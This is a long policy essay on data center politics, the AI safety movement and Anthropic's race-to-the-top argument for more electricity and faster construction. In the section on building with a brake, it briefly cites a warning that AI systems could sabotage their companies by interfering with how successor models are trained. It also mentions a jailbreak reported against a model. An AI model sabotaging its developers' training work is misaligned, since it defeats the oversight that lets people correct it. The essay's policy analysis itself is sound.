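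#### Masley's case against joining the backlash

Andy Masley, a writer in the effective altruism movement, is well known for disputing claims about AI's use of water and energy. Because he is very worried about advanced AI, people ask him why he doesn't let the false claims stand if they slow AI development. He says he is uncertain but thinks the backlash is neutral to somewhat negative for safety.

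Masley's first reason is that local bans hardly slow AI. Developers move rejected projects elsewhere, and the training that produces dangerous abilities happens at perhaps a dozen campuses. No local ban has stopped any of them. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state delays AI by 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody builds the blocked data centers anywhere else.

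That estimate is hard to reconcile with Masley's own exception, which is that he could be wrong if the backlash leads to a national moratorium with strict export controls. If every state had a ban and each delayed developers by 5 to 10 hours, the total would be 250 to 500 hours, or about 10 to 21 days. Either a national moratorium would have to last many years to matter, or the estimate does not apply to states such as Texas and Virginia, where developers build the most. The second seems more likely, and some advocates who oppose the moratorium expect a year's national freeze to delay developers by months. Masley is probably right about most states but too confident about those with the most construction.

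Masley also argues that a shortage of data centers would mainly hurt ordinary users and would not affect training. This is doubtful, because developers can move computing between serving users and training, and about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training. A company short of capacity might well limit its users first, as he expects, but a long shortage would force it to cut experiments too.

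Masley's political argument is stronger. A politician who supports a moratorium gets credit for being tough on AI, and voters may then think the problem is solved when someone proposes rules for the models themselves. Masley admits that the public could get both a moratorium and rules for models, but legislators have limited time, and the campaign against data centers has far more of the public's attention.

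Masley's last reason is honesty. Advocates already ask people to believe something that sounds like science fiction, so they can't risk repeating statistics they know are wrong. This could easily have happened at Allam's press conference, where an advocate standing beside her would have had to correct her or keep quiet. She said that electricity near new data centers costs as much as 267 percent more than five years ago, and that a $200 bill could therefore reach $534 in another five. A 267 percent rise would take the bill to $734, and the widely reported 267 percent figure was for wholesale prices, which make up only part of a household bill.

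Masley mentions the companies mainly to say that they go elsewhere rather than fight local opposition. He doesn't discuss what they ask of the federal government. He concludes that communities would usually accept data centers if they knew all the drawbacks and benefits. That conclusion helps the companies, but he reaches it from his own reading of the numbers.

#### Arguments for and against an alliance

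Some advocates think the safety movement should join local campaigns against data centers and add its own demands. They point out that residents have found the one part of the AI industry over which ordinary people have power, while safety groups were spending millions on a single congressional race. An advocate could help a county commissioner write a data center ban and ask for a clause forbidding companies to release untested models in the county. Ballot measures could include similar clauses, and even a losing measure puts a message before millions of voters.

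A county almost certainly has no power to enforce such a clause, and supporters of the idea accept that. They want it to get people asking what an untested model is. The ballot measure plan has a more practical flaw, because many states limit a measure to one subject and a court could remove one that covers more. This part of the debate also bears most directly on the companies' position, because the plan's supporters think safety advocates would do better as allies of data center opponents than by praising data centers while asking for technical rules.

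Advocates who consider the Sanders bill dangerous reply that a temporary freeze would leave existing data centers running, and that developers would spend the time improving their methods and preparing power supplies. They worry more that the bill could make every later safety law look like left-wing environmentalism and drive Republicans away, because voters associate a ban on data centers with concerns about water and electricity. Advocates in this group would rather work toward a treaty against superintelligence, with inspectors who monitor large data centers. Some add that if powerful AI is coming anyway, they want companies with safety researchers in a free country to build it. Anthropic makes nearly the same argument, but these advocates use it to oppose a moratorium, without endorsing 50 GW of new power.

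The fear that a moratorium would look purely left-wing has weakened since March. In a Heatmap poll, 55 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats supported a national moratorium. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, called for a temporary one in August, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026).

### Whether opponents notice which company is involved

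Most people who oppose a data center do so for local reasons and pay no attention to which company claims to care about safety, so the companies' position cannot hurt their opinion of safety advocates.

For residents, this is mostly right. Few data center opponents mention the dangers of AI when they answer in their own words, according to Gallup's poll and Masley's reading of a Heatmap poll. At the Humans First protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, Transformer's reporter met more than 30 people demonstrating against a CoreWeave data center. Few seemed to know anything about Humans First beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, a local organizer, had only just learned of Kremer's role in the January 6 rally and wanted to talk about the data center. Protesters who pay so little attention to the group that called the protest are unlikely to care who funds a research institute in San Francisco.

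Some of the opposition to data centers goes beyond local concerns. In the Heatmap poll, people were as likely to support a moratorium for the whole country as for their own state. Someone who cared only about noise and traffic nearby would have no reason to stop construction in other states. Brookings, like Schneier and Nathan Sanders, sees opposition to data centers as an outlet for wider worries about AI. Platformer lists fear for jobs among the main causes. These broader concerns are more useful to safety advocates than complaints about water would be, but they are still not about extinction.

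The reply also leaves out the people advocates most need to persuade: the candidates, legislators and national organizers who have more influence over AI laws than residents do. They noticed Anthropic's money in both North Carolina and New York. In spring 2026 Ocasio-Cortez asked Democrats to refuse donations from the AI industry. Some opponents see political money as part of the problem with data centers. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Democratic primary in Michigan in August, told voters that such projects will keep being pushed on communities until those communities are protected from corrupting money.

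Local opponents' motives create a different risk for advocates who want an alliance with them. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) describes an NPR analysis that found more than $45 million of political advertising about data centers between January and August. Both parties' advertisements mostly attacked tax breaks and electricity bills. A Republican operative told NPR that the most popular position was to allow data centers that pay for their own energy. If the companies' pledges on bills work, or a law makes them binding, many opponents may be satisfied, and advocates who had relied on their votes would have to rebuild support.

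### The choices open to an advocate

A safety advocate can support the build-out, oppose it, ask for conditions, or stay out of the debate. There are real examples of each, though one of them, the Institute for Progress (IFP), which has a plan for Special Compute Zones, is more a general technology think tank than a safety group.

| Choice and example | With companies | With data center opponents | With legislators |
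|---|---|---|---|
| Support: Masley | No conflict over construction | Loses most of them | Credible on facts, but asks them to defy voters |
| Oppose: Humans First | Attacks from industry allies | Gains protesters and local contacts | Reaches populists; Kremer's past puts others off |
| Ask for conditions: IFP | Offers them speed in return for security | Gains little without terms on bills and noise | Offers a bargain both parties could accept |
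| Keep out: Public First Action | Keeps Anthropic's help | Distrust where it spends against their candidates | Can support members of both parties |

Supporting the expansion is the weakest political strategy for safety advocates. The companies already have money and lobbyists to promote it. In August the pro-AI group Build American AI began a campaign for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). An advocate who joins in adds little and gives up the chance to work with opponents of data centers. Masley has a different reason for his position. He thinks the opponents are wrong on the facts and says so, which is worth doing regardless of what it gains him.

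Opposing data centers can bring a safety group new supporters, but it also changes the group. Humans First moved from AI safety to data centers within months, and its members may not follow if it returns to AI safety. Whether the group helps safety depends on whether Kremer can interest them in rules for AI models. She has said that she argues both for such rules and against data centers when she talks to members of Congress.

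Staying out of the data center debate works only if a group also stays out of races where data centers are a major issue. Public First Action said almost nothing about data centers, then helped defeat a candidate who had made them central to her campaign. It could have avoided much of the resentment by staying out of that primary or by explaining why it preferred Foushee. The group will face the same choice in 2028, since candidates in both parties now campaign against data centers.

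Asking for conditions on expansion looks like the best option for most advocates, provided the terms include something for residents. IFP's plan covers the theft of models but offers residents little. The AI Pact offers residents more but does little about theft. It asks candidates to oppose tax breaks and backroom deals for data centers but doesn't require a moratorium. Nearly all its signers are Democrats, including Justin Pearson, who became known for fighting pollution from the Memphis data centers that Anthropic now rents. Advocates could combine the two approaches by asking that a developer pay its full power costs, publish its agreements with local officials and let outsiders test its models before it gets a faster permit. Anthropic already says it accepts versions of the first and third conditions, so an advocate could ask for both without losing its help. If the company refused to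 have them written into a permit, the advocate would have reason to doubt its commitment.

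## Whether a race to the top requires more electricity

If a careful company must stay at the frontier to influence its rivals, it needs enough electricity to train frontier models. Anthropic's race-to-the-top argument therefore justifies much of the power the company has contracted for. It is a much weaker reason to ask the government to speed up construction for every developer, because that makes AI advance faster without moving Anthropic ahead of anyone. Other arguments provide some of the missing justification, but most of them support a narrower request than the one Anthropic made.

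### How the theory works

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company worried about AI would build it. Some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to learn how those methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people who work with them can gather convincing evidence. Anthropic acknowledged a difficult trade-off. It wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

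This is an argument for having frontier models to study, and it has little bearing on other companies. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the document, Matuschak found no discussion of why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work or of how the company would resist its own strong incentives to accelerate.

Dario Amodei described the "race to the top" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*) as pushing other developers to do the right thing by setting an example. Fortune (2025) reports that he contrasts it with a "race to the bottom", in which companies release products as quickly as possible regardless of the risks. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped policies like its own would become voluntary industry standards or shape later laws.

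As a series of steps, the theory is:

1. A careful company stays at the frontier, where customers, job candidates and officials pay attention to it.
2. It adopts a safety practice that costs money or time.
3. Rivals copy the practice, because customers and employees come to expect it or because a law requires it.
4. The copying removes more risk than the company adds by competing.

The last step is an inequality:

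c × s > a

*s* is how much the practice would reduce the risk of catastrophe if every frontier developer adopted it, *c* is the share of that reduction due to the company's example, and *a* is the risk the company adds by speeding up the race. Suppose a practice would cut the risk by 2 percentage points if everyone adopted it, and the company's example accounts for half of that. The left side is then 1 point, so the theory holds only if the company's presence at the frontier adds less than 1 point of risk. Any benefit from the company's own safety research would add to the left side.

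Nobody can measure these quantities, but the inequality shows what evidence would matter. It leaves out the benefits of AI, so someone who thinks earlier cures for diseases are worth the danger can favor more electricity without any theory about rivals.

Electricity affects both sides of the inequality. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he still holds his hypothesis that AI progress comes largely from using large amounts of computing power, and that newer training methods follow the same pattern. If he is right, electricity keeps the company at the frontier, as step 1 requires, and also increases *a*.

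### What rivals have copied

The best evidence that companies copy Anthropic's safety practices is the spread of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In this policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more dangerous. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need better protection against misuse and theft. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have adopted such a framework. Anthropic reports that some companies also built filters like its own against biological weapons, and that California, New York and the European Union have started to require safety frameworks by law.

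Anthropic shares the credit for these frameworks with governments, which persuaded 16 companies to promise them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Several of the 11 companies that published frameworks did so only after the summit. But Anthropic's policy came first and gave the others a model, so its example clearly had some effect. In a talk whose transcript The Singju Post published, Amodei made the modest claim that Anthropic had often led on these issues but had sometimes followed other companies.

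Anthropic weakened the policy when its promises became hard to keep. Early versions implied that the company would pause if it could not keep a model's risks acceptable, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. But the new policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop government hackers from stealing a model, which the old policy had presented as Anthropic's own commitment.

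Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. The promise doesn't cover what is probably the most likely case, in which several companies have similarly capable models and some are careless.

The old promise was weaker than many people believed, because an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones was about to reach the same level of danger. Williams and Freund had already thought an actual pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest revision to a promise that the company would not keep. Zvi is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund share part of this worry. Companies that modeled their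 frameworks on Anthropic's may now weaken their own commitments too, without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

The record suggests that *c* falls as a practice gets more expensive. Rivals copied published frameworks and filters, which Anthropic found it could put in place at reasonable cost. Anthropic did not trust its rivals to match a pause, so it gave up its own. The more expensive practices are probably also the ones that would reduce risk the most.

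Promises about electricity bills are a second test of whether companies copy each other, although they have nothing to do with catastrophe. Microsoft and OpenAI made their pledges a few weeks before Anthropic. Only Anthropic offered to cover increases in market prices, the costliest part of its pledge. The cheaper promises spread under political pressure, but the White House pledge that OpenAI and six other companies signed afterward does not include an offer to cover those increases.

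In both cases, governments did much to spread the practices. A company that wants its own practices to spread can therefore support a law requiring them, an approach that doesn't depend on building power plants for its competitors.

### Power for one company and power for all

Obtaining power for oneself and lobbying for everyone's power have different effects on the race. Suppose three developers have 10 GW between them, and A is the careful one:

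| Developer | At the start | All supplies double | Only A's supply doubles | A rents 2 GW from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 GW (20%) | 4 GW (20%) | 4 GW (33%) | 4 GW (40%) |
| B | 3 GW (30%) | 6 GW (30%) | 3 GW (25%) | 3 GW (30%) |
| C | 5 GW (50%) | 10 GW (50%) | 5 GW (42%) | 3 GW (30%) |
| Total | 10 GW | 20 GW | 12 GW | 10 GW |

When all supplies double, nobody's share changes, but everyone moves faster. At the growth rates that Epoch AI found for training power (2.2 times a year) and hardware efficiency (1.4 times), the computation in a run grows about 3.1 times a year, so a doubling is worth about seven months:

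ln 2 ÷ ln 3.1 = 0.61 years

If every developer's power doubled, each would reach a given amount of training computation seven months sooner. A, with 40 percent of C's power, would still trail C by about ten months. The gain would be smaller if algorithms were also improving, and would fall to just under four months if they tripled the effectiveness of each unit of computation every year.

Lobbying for more electricity for everyone does not make A's example more persuasive. It raises *a* without changing the left side of the inequality, so the theory becomes harder to satisfy unless the lobbying brings some separate benefit for safety.

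Anthropic's contracts do better on this test. Its deal with SpaceX resembles the last column of the table. The deal fits the race to the top better than Anthropic's other large contracts because it moved existing computing power from a rival to Anthropic, though SpaceX can spend the rent on new data centers. Most of Anthropic's other contracts are for new capacity, so they increase both its share of computing power and the total.

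*Build AI in America* proposes increasing the electricity supply for Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic, and its 50 GW figure includes their needs. Anthropic welcomed the competition among American companies to train larger models, which it said could create enormous opportunities for innovation. It made its case on national security and economic grounds, promising tens of thousands of jobs, greater "energy dominance" and secure access to the most capable AI. OpenAI's case for 100 GW a year rests mainly on competition with China.

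So neither company told the government that the race to the top was its reason. Anthropic may still have had it in mind, and its position would be consistent if more electricity for everyone helped safety in some other way.

### Arguments for more power for everyone

#### Rivals with their own clouds

Anthropic rents nearly all of its computing, partly from Google, which trains competing models in its own data centers. When power is scarce, a data center owner can serve itself first, so new supply might help Anthropic more than its rivals. In the example above, if the three developers divided the 10 GW of new power equally, A would have 5.3 GW and its share would rise from 20 to 27 percent.

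This was a reasonable worry in 2025, when Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. It is less convincing now that the company has arranged for 15 GW, more than its own estimate of what a leading developer would need in 2028. Faster permits also help the companies with the most money to build, including Google. If a shortage at Anthropic were the problem, the company could have asked for priority for developers that lack their own clouds or that meet a safety standard.

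#### Building abroad

Anthropic also asked whether America would "offshore" its AI infrastructure. If developers would build every blocked data center abroad, faster American permits would change only where the data centers are built. Suppose American rules block 10 GW and developers build 6 GW of it abroad. Faster permits would then add 4 GW to the world's total and bring the other 6 GW to the United States, where American officials can more easily inspect it and enforce security rules.

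The campus planned for Anthropic in Queensland shows a weakness in this argument. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips freely and coordinate their AI rules. A data center in Australia would be inside that coalition, so losing it to Australia should not worry him much. The argument is stronger when the data center would otherwise go to an authoritarian country. But the American government can already limit construction there by controlling chip exports, and Amodei wants stricter controls.

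#### An American lead

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that stopping AI or even slowing it substantially is "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would continue if democracies stopped. He proposes denying those countries chips and chip-making equipment for a few years, giving democracies a "buffer" of time they could use to build powerful AI more carefully while staying ahead.

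Chip controls and American power plants both lengthen a lead, but they do it differently. Suppose American developers would reach some dangerous capability in 24 months and Chinese developers in 36:

- **Chip controls** delay the Chinese developers by 12 months, to month 48. The Americans can spend an extra year on safety, finish in month 36 and still have their original lead of 12 months.
- **Doubling American power** moves the American date forward by seven months, to month 17. The lead grows from 12 months to 19. If the Americans spend the extra seven months on safety, they are back at month 24, where they began.

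The added power would bring the dangerous model seven months sooner, so the seven months it gains for safety work only make up for the time lost. Those months would still have some value because researchers could study the model itself before its release, and Anthropic considers such study essential. But governments and everyone else would have less time to prepare before the model existed. Chip controls don't shorten that time, and they target the resource that China lacks.

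A national lead also does not give any one company time to be careful. If four or five American developers are close together, each has to worry about the others. Anthropic's policy promises a delay only when the company is well ahead or its close competitors are all careful. Amodei recognizes this problem and wants a common legal framework to govern the race among companies in democracies. Until such a framework exists, nothing requires developers to use the lead for safety.

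#### A hearing for regulation

Supporting construction might make officials more willing to listen to Anthropic about safety, though there is little sign of this so far. The administration adopted several measures that Anthropic had proposed in July 2025 but attached no safety conditions, and later that year its AI adviser accused the company of spreading fear. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that discussions of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".

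By June, Amodei saw more openness among policymakers, which he attributed to a public backlash against unregulated AI and to clear evidence of AI's risks, especially the ability of the model Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in software. He regards hostility to data centers as largely an expression of wider economic worries about AI. If he is right, data center opponents were part of the backlash that helped his proposals, and may have helped them more than Anthropic's support for construction did.

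Nobody can know how the administration would have treated Anthropic if the company had opposed new data centers, and the administration might have ignored it. But Anthropic could have stayed neutral on federal permits and obtained its own power, as many large customers do.

### Building with a brake

A developer can support rapid construction and still want someone to be able to stop a dangerous model. This is roughly Amodei's position. His June essay compares AI to aircraft and proposes a system like the one the Federal Aviation Administration runs:

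- A qualified outside body would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.
- The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three dangers.
- The government could block a model's release, or reverse it, if the risk was unacceptable.
- The law would confine this power to the four dangers and include protection against political favoritism.

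Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

The proposal makes the position consistent in principle, since a country can have abundant computing power and still forbid a particular model. But it restricts deployment, not training or construction, and some of the danger arises before a model is deployed. The RSP warns that sabotage by AI systems is most likely, for now, inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with how its successors are trained. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its own systems, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A restriction on deployment would have to cover this internal use to be effective, and Amodei's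 essay does not clearly say that it would.

More electricity also gives governments less time to create a way to slow AI development. Amodei worries that the first steps toward regulation are at least a year behind AI's progress, and doubling everyone's electricity would put them several months further behind. Anthropic's 50 GW estimate was for 2028. In January 2026 Amodei thought AI might surpass everyone's abilities within one to two years, so the added capacity would arrive around the time he expects AI to become most dangerous.

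*When AI builds itself* conflicts most directly with the request for faster construction. Anthropic writes there that slowing AI down to gain time would probably be good if it could be done effectively. It lists the pace of grid expansion among the things that might limit progress, and says that governments and societies would have the most time to adapt if progress stalled. If AI systems come to design their successors, it expects the pace to depend on computing power and on how quickly those systems find more efficient methods. By Anthropic's account, building power plants faster could remove a limit on the speed of AI progress.

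The company argues that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Slow grid connections hold back careful and careless American developers alike, unless they find power elsewhere, as Musk's company did with gas turbines. Long waits may therefore favor the developers most willing to work around them. This is probably a better safety argument for faster connections than the comparison with China, though it is somewhat weaker now that Anthropic has bought its own gas generators.

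#### Whether anyone could verify a pause

Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other frontier developers did so and everyone could verify it. Very large data centers might make verification easier, since satellites can see them and Epoch AI already tracks many of them. But seeing a data center does not show whether its chips are training a model or serving customers, and Anthropic says training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the amount of computing infrastructure makes a slowdown harder to monitor or enforce.

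#### The order against Fable and Mythos

Two days after Amodei published his essay, the government stopped two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take them down. Amazon had warned officials that a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, worked on Fable. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026), the Commerce Department required American approval before any foreign national could use the models.

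The order showed that a government can restrict a model within hours, however many data centers its developer has. It differed from the brake Amodei had in mind because it followed a warning from a company that invests in Anthropic and sells its own models, rather than coming from a general testing system. It also applied to Anthropic while competitors continued, the kind of uneven slowdown that Anthropic thinks may make everyone less safe.

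Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the order also cut allied governments off from a model important to their security. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" for the government's action. Trump said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" in its response.

### What long contracts do to a pause

On the day Amodei published his essay, investors announced the $35 billion financing arrangement for chips that Anthropic would rent. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) reports that the wider program should support more than 20 GW of projects by 2028. It argues that each new data center and chip order makes collective restraint harder, because a slowdown would disrupt plans to repay debt as well as research plans.

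Anthropic's finances support this. Its commitments average about $106 billion a year through 2030, so its revenue has to grow by more than half from its third-quarter 2026 level to cover them, before salaries and other costs.

The effect of a pause depends on what Anthropic stops doing. If it stopped training new models but kept selling the existing ones, it could use the idle chips to serve customers, since it has more demand than it can meet. It can also leave some contracts early, including the SpaceX deal. A training pause of a few months therefore looks affordable. A long pause, or a ban on releasing better models, would threaten the growth that Anthropic needs to meet its later payments.

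The contracts also give landlords, lenders, chip suppliers and utilities a reason to oppose a pause, because they could lose money even if every developer stopped at once. Amodei described a version of this problem in January, when he wrote that AI data centers already account for a substantial part of American economic growth, which ties technology companies' interests to the government's and can create perverse incentives. His first remedy was for companies to choose not to take part. But a government that relies on data centers for growth has a reason to resist a pause whatever one company chooses, and *Build AI in America* presented economic growth to the government as a reason to build more of them.

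Anthropic could make a pause cheaper by negotiating contracts that suspend payments if a government orders a pause or all frontier developers agree to one. Landlords and lenders would charge more for such terms. Paying more would be good evidence that the company wants to keep the option to pause.

### Whether safety-minded founders sped up AI

Some critics think the inequality did not hold even before Anthropic existed. Dario Amodei helped lead OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book *Empire of AI* (2025) that he wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred to increase the scale gradually. He reasoned that a large lead would give OpenAI time to make the model safe before others caught up.

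OpenAI's lead did not last. In 2020 it published the GPT-3 paper and began selling access to the model, and Hao writes that researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta then pressed for large models of their own. Several of Anthropic's future founders had also published the scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably with more computing power. Anthropic lists both the scaling laws and GPT-3 as its founding team's work. The founders then left OpenAI and started another competitor. This history should make people cautious about the argument that an American lead would buy time, since the earlier attempt to buy time by going faster helped persuade rivals to join the race.

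Anthropic's defenders mostly reply that someone else would have built these systems anyway. Amodei writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* objects that he treats the commercial race as an external force of nature. In 2019 the race did depend heavily on a few people. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, but according to Hao, the company's leaders did not fully commit to giant models until ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. But training GPT-3 probably cost no more than about $10 million, and computing was getting cheaper, so other companies could soon have afforded it. Without Amodei's team, the boom might have come a year or two later, though any such figure is a guess.

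Anthropic can also cite an example of restraint. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began releasing Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Anthropic's caution meant giving up a chance to start the AI boom itself. In 2026, however, Anthropic has been pressing its partners to finish data centers sooner.

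The critics and Anthropic also disagree about what counts as safety work. Amodei and other safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The technique made models better behaved but also much easier to sell, so critics count it as acceleration. Anthropic insists that it was safety research, because later safety methods built on it and because it showed developers that a safer model could also be a more useful product. Both descriptions are accurate. The technique is the race to the top at its most successful, since rivals adopted it for commercial reasons, but it also shows that one act can increase both sides of the inequality.

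The reply that someone else would have done it is stronger for Anthropic's own contracts today than it was for GPT-3. At least five American developers now train frontier models, and if Anthropic had less electricity, the others would continue at nearly the same speed. The reply is weaker for lobbying, because a change in federal rules helps all of them at once. But the government probably would have made many of the same changes without Anthropic, in which case Anthropic's request did little to speed up AI. Anthropic's support was still worth something to an administration that wanted faster construction, and Anthropic gave it without asking for safety conditions in return.
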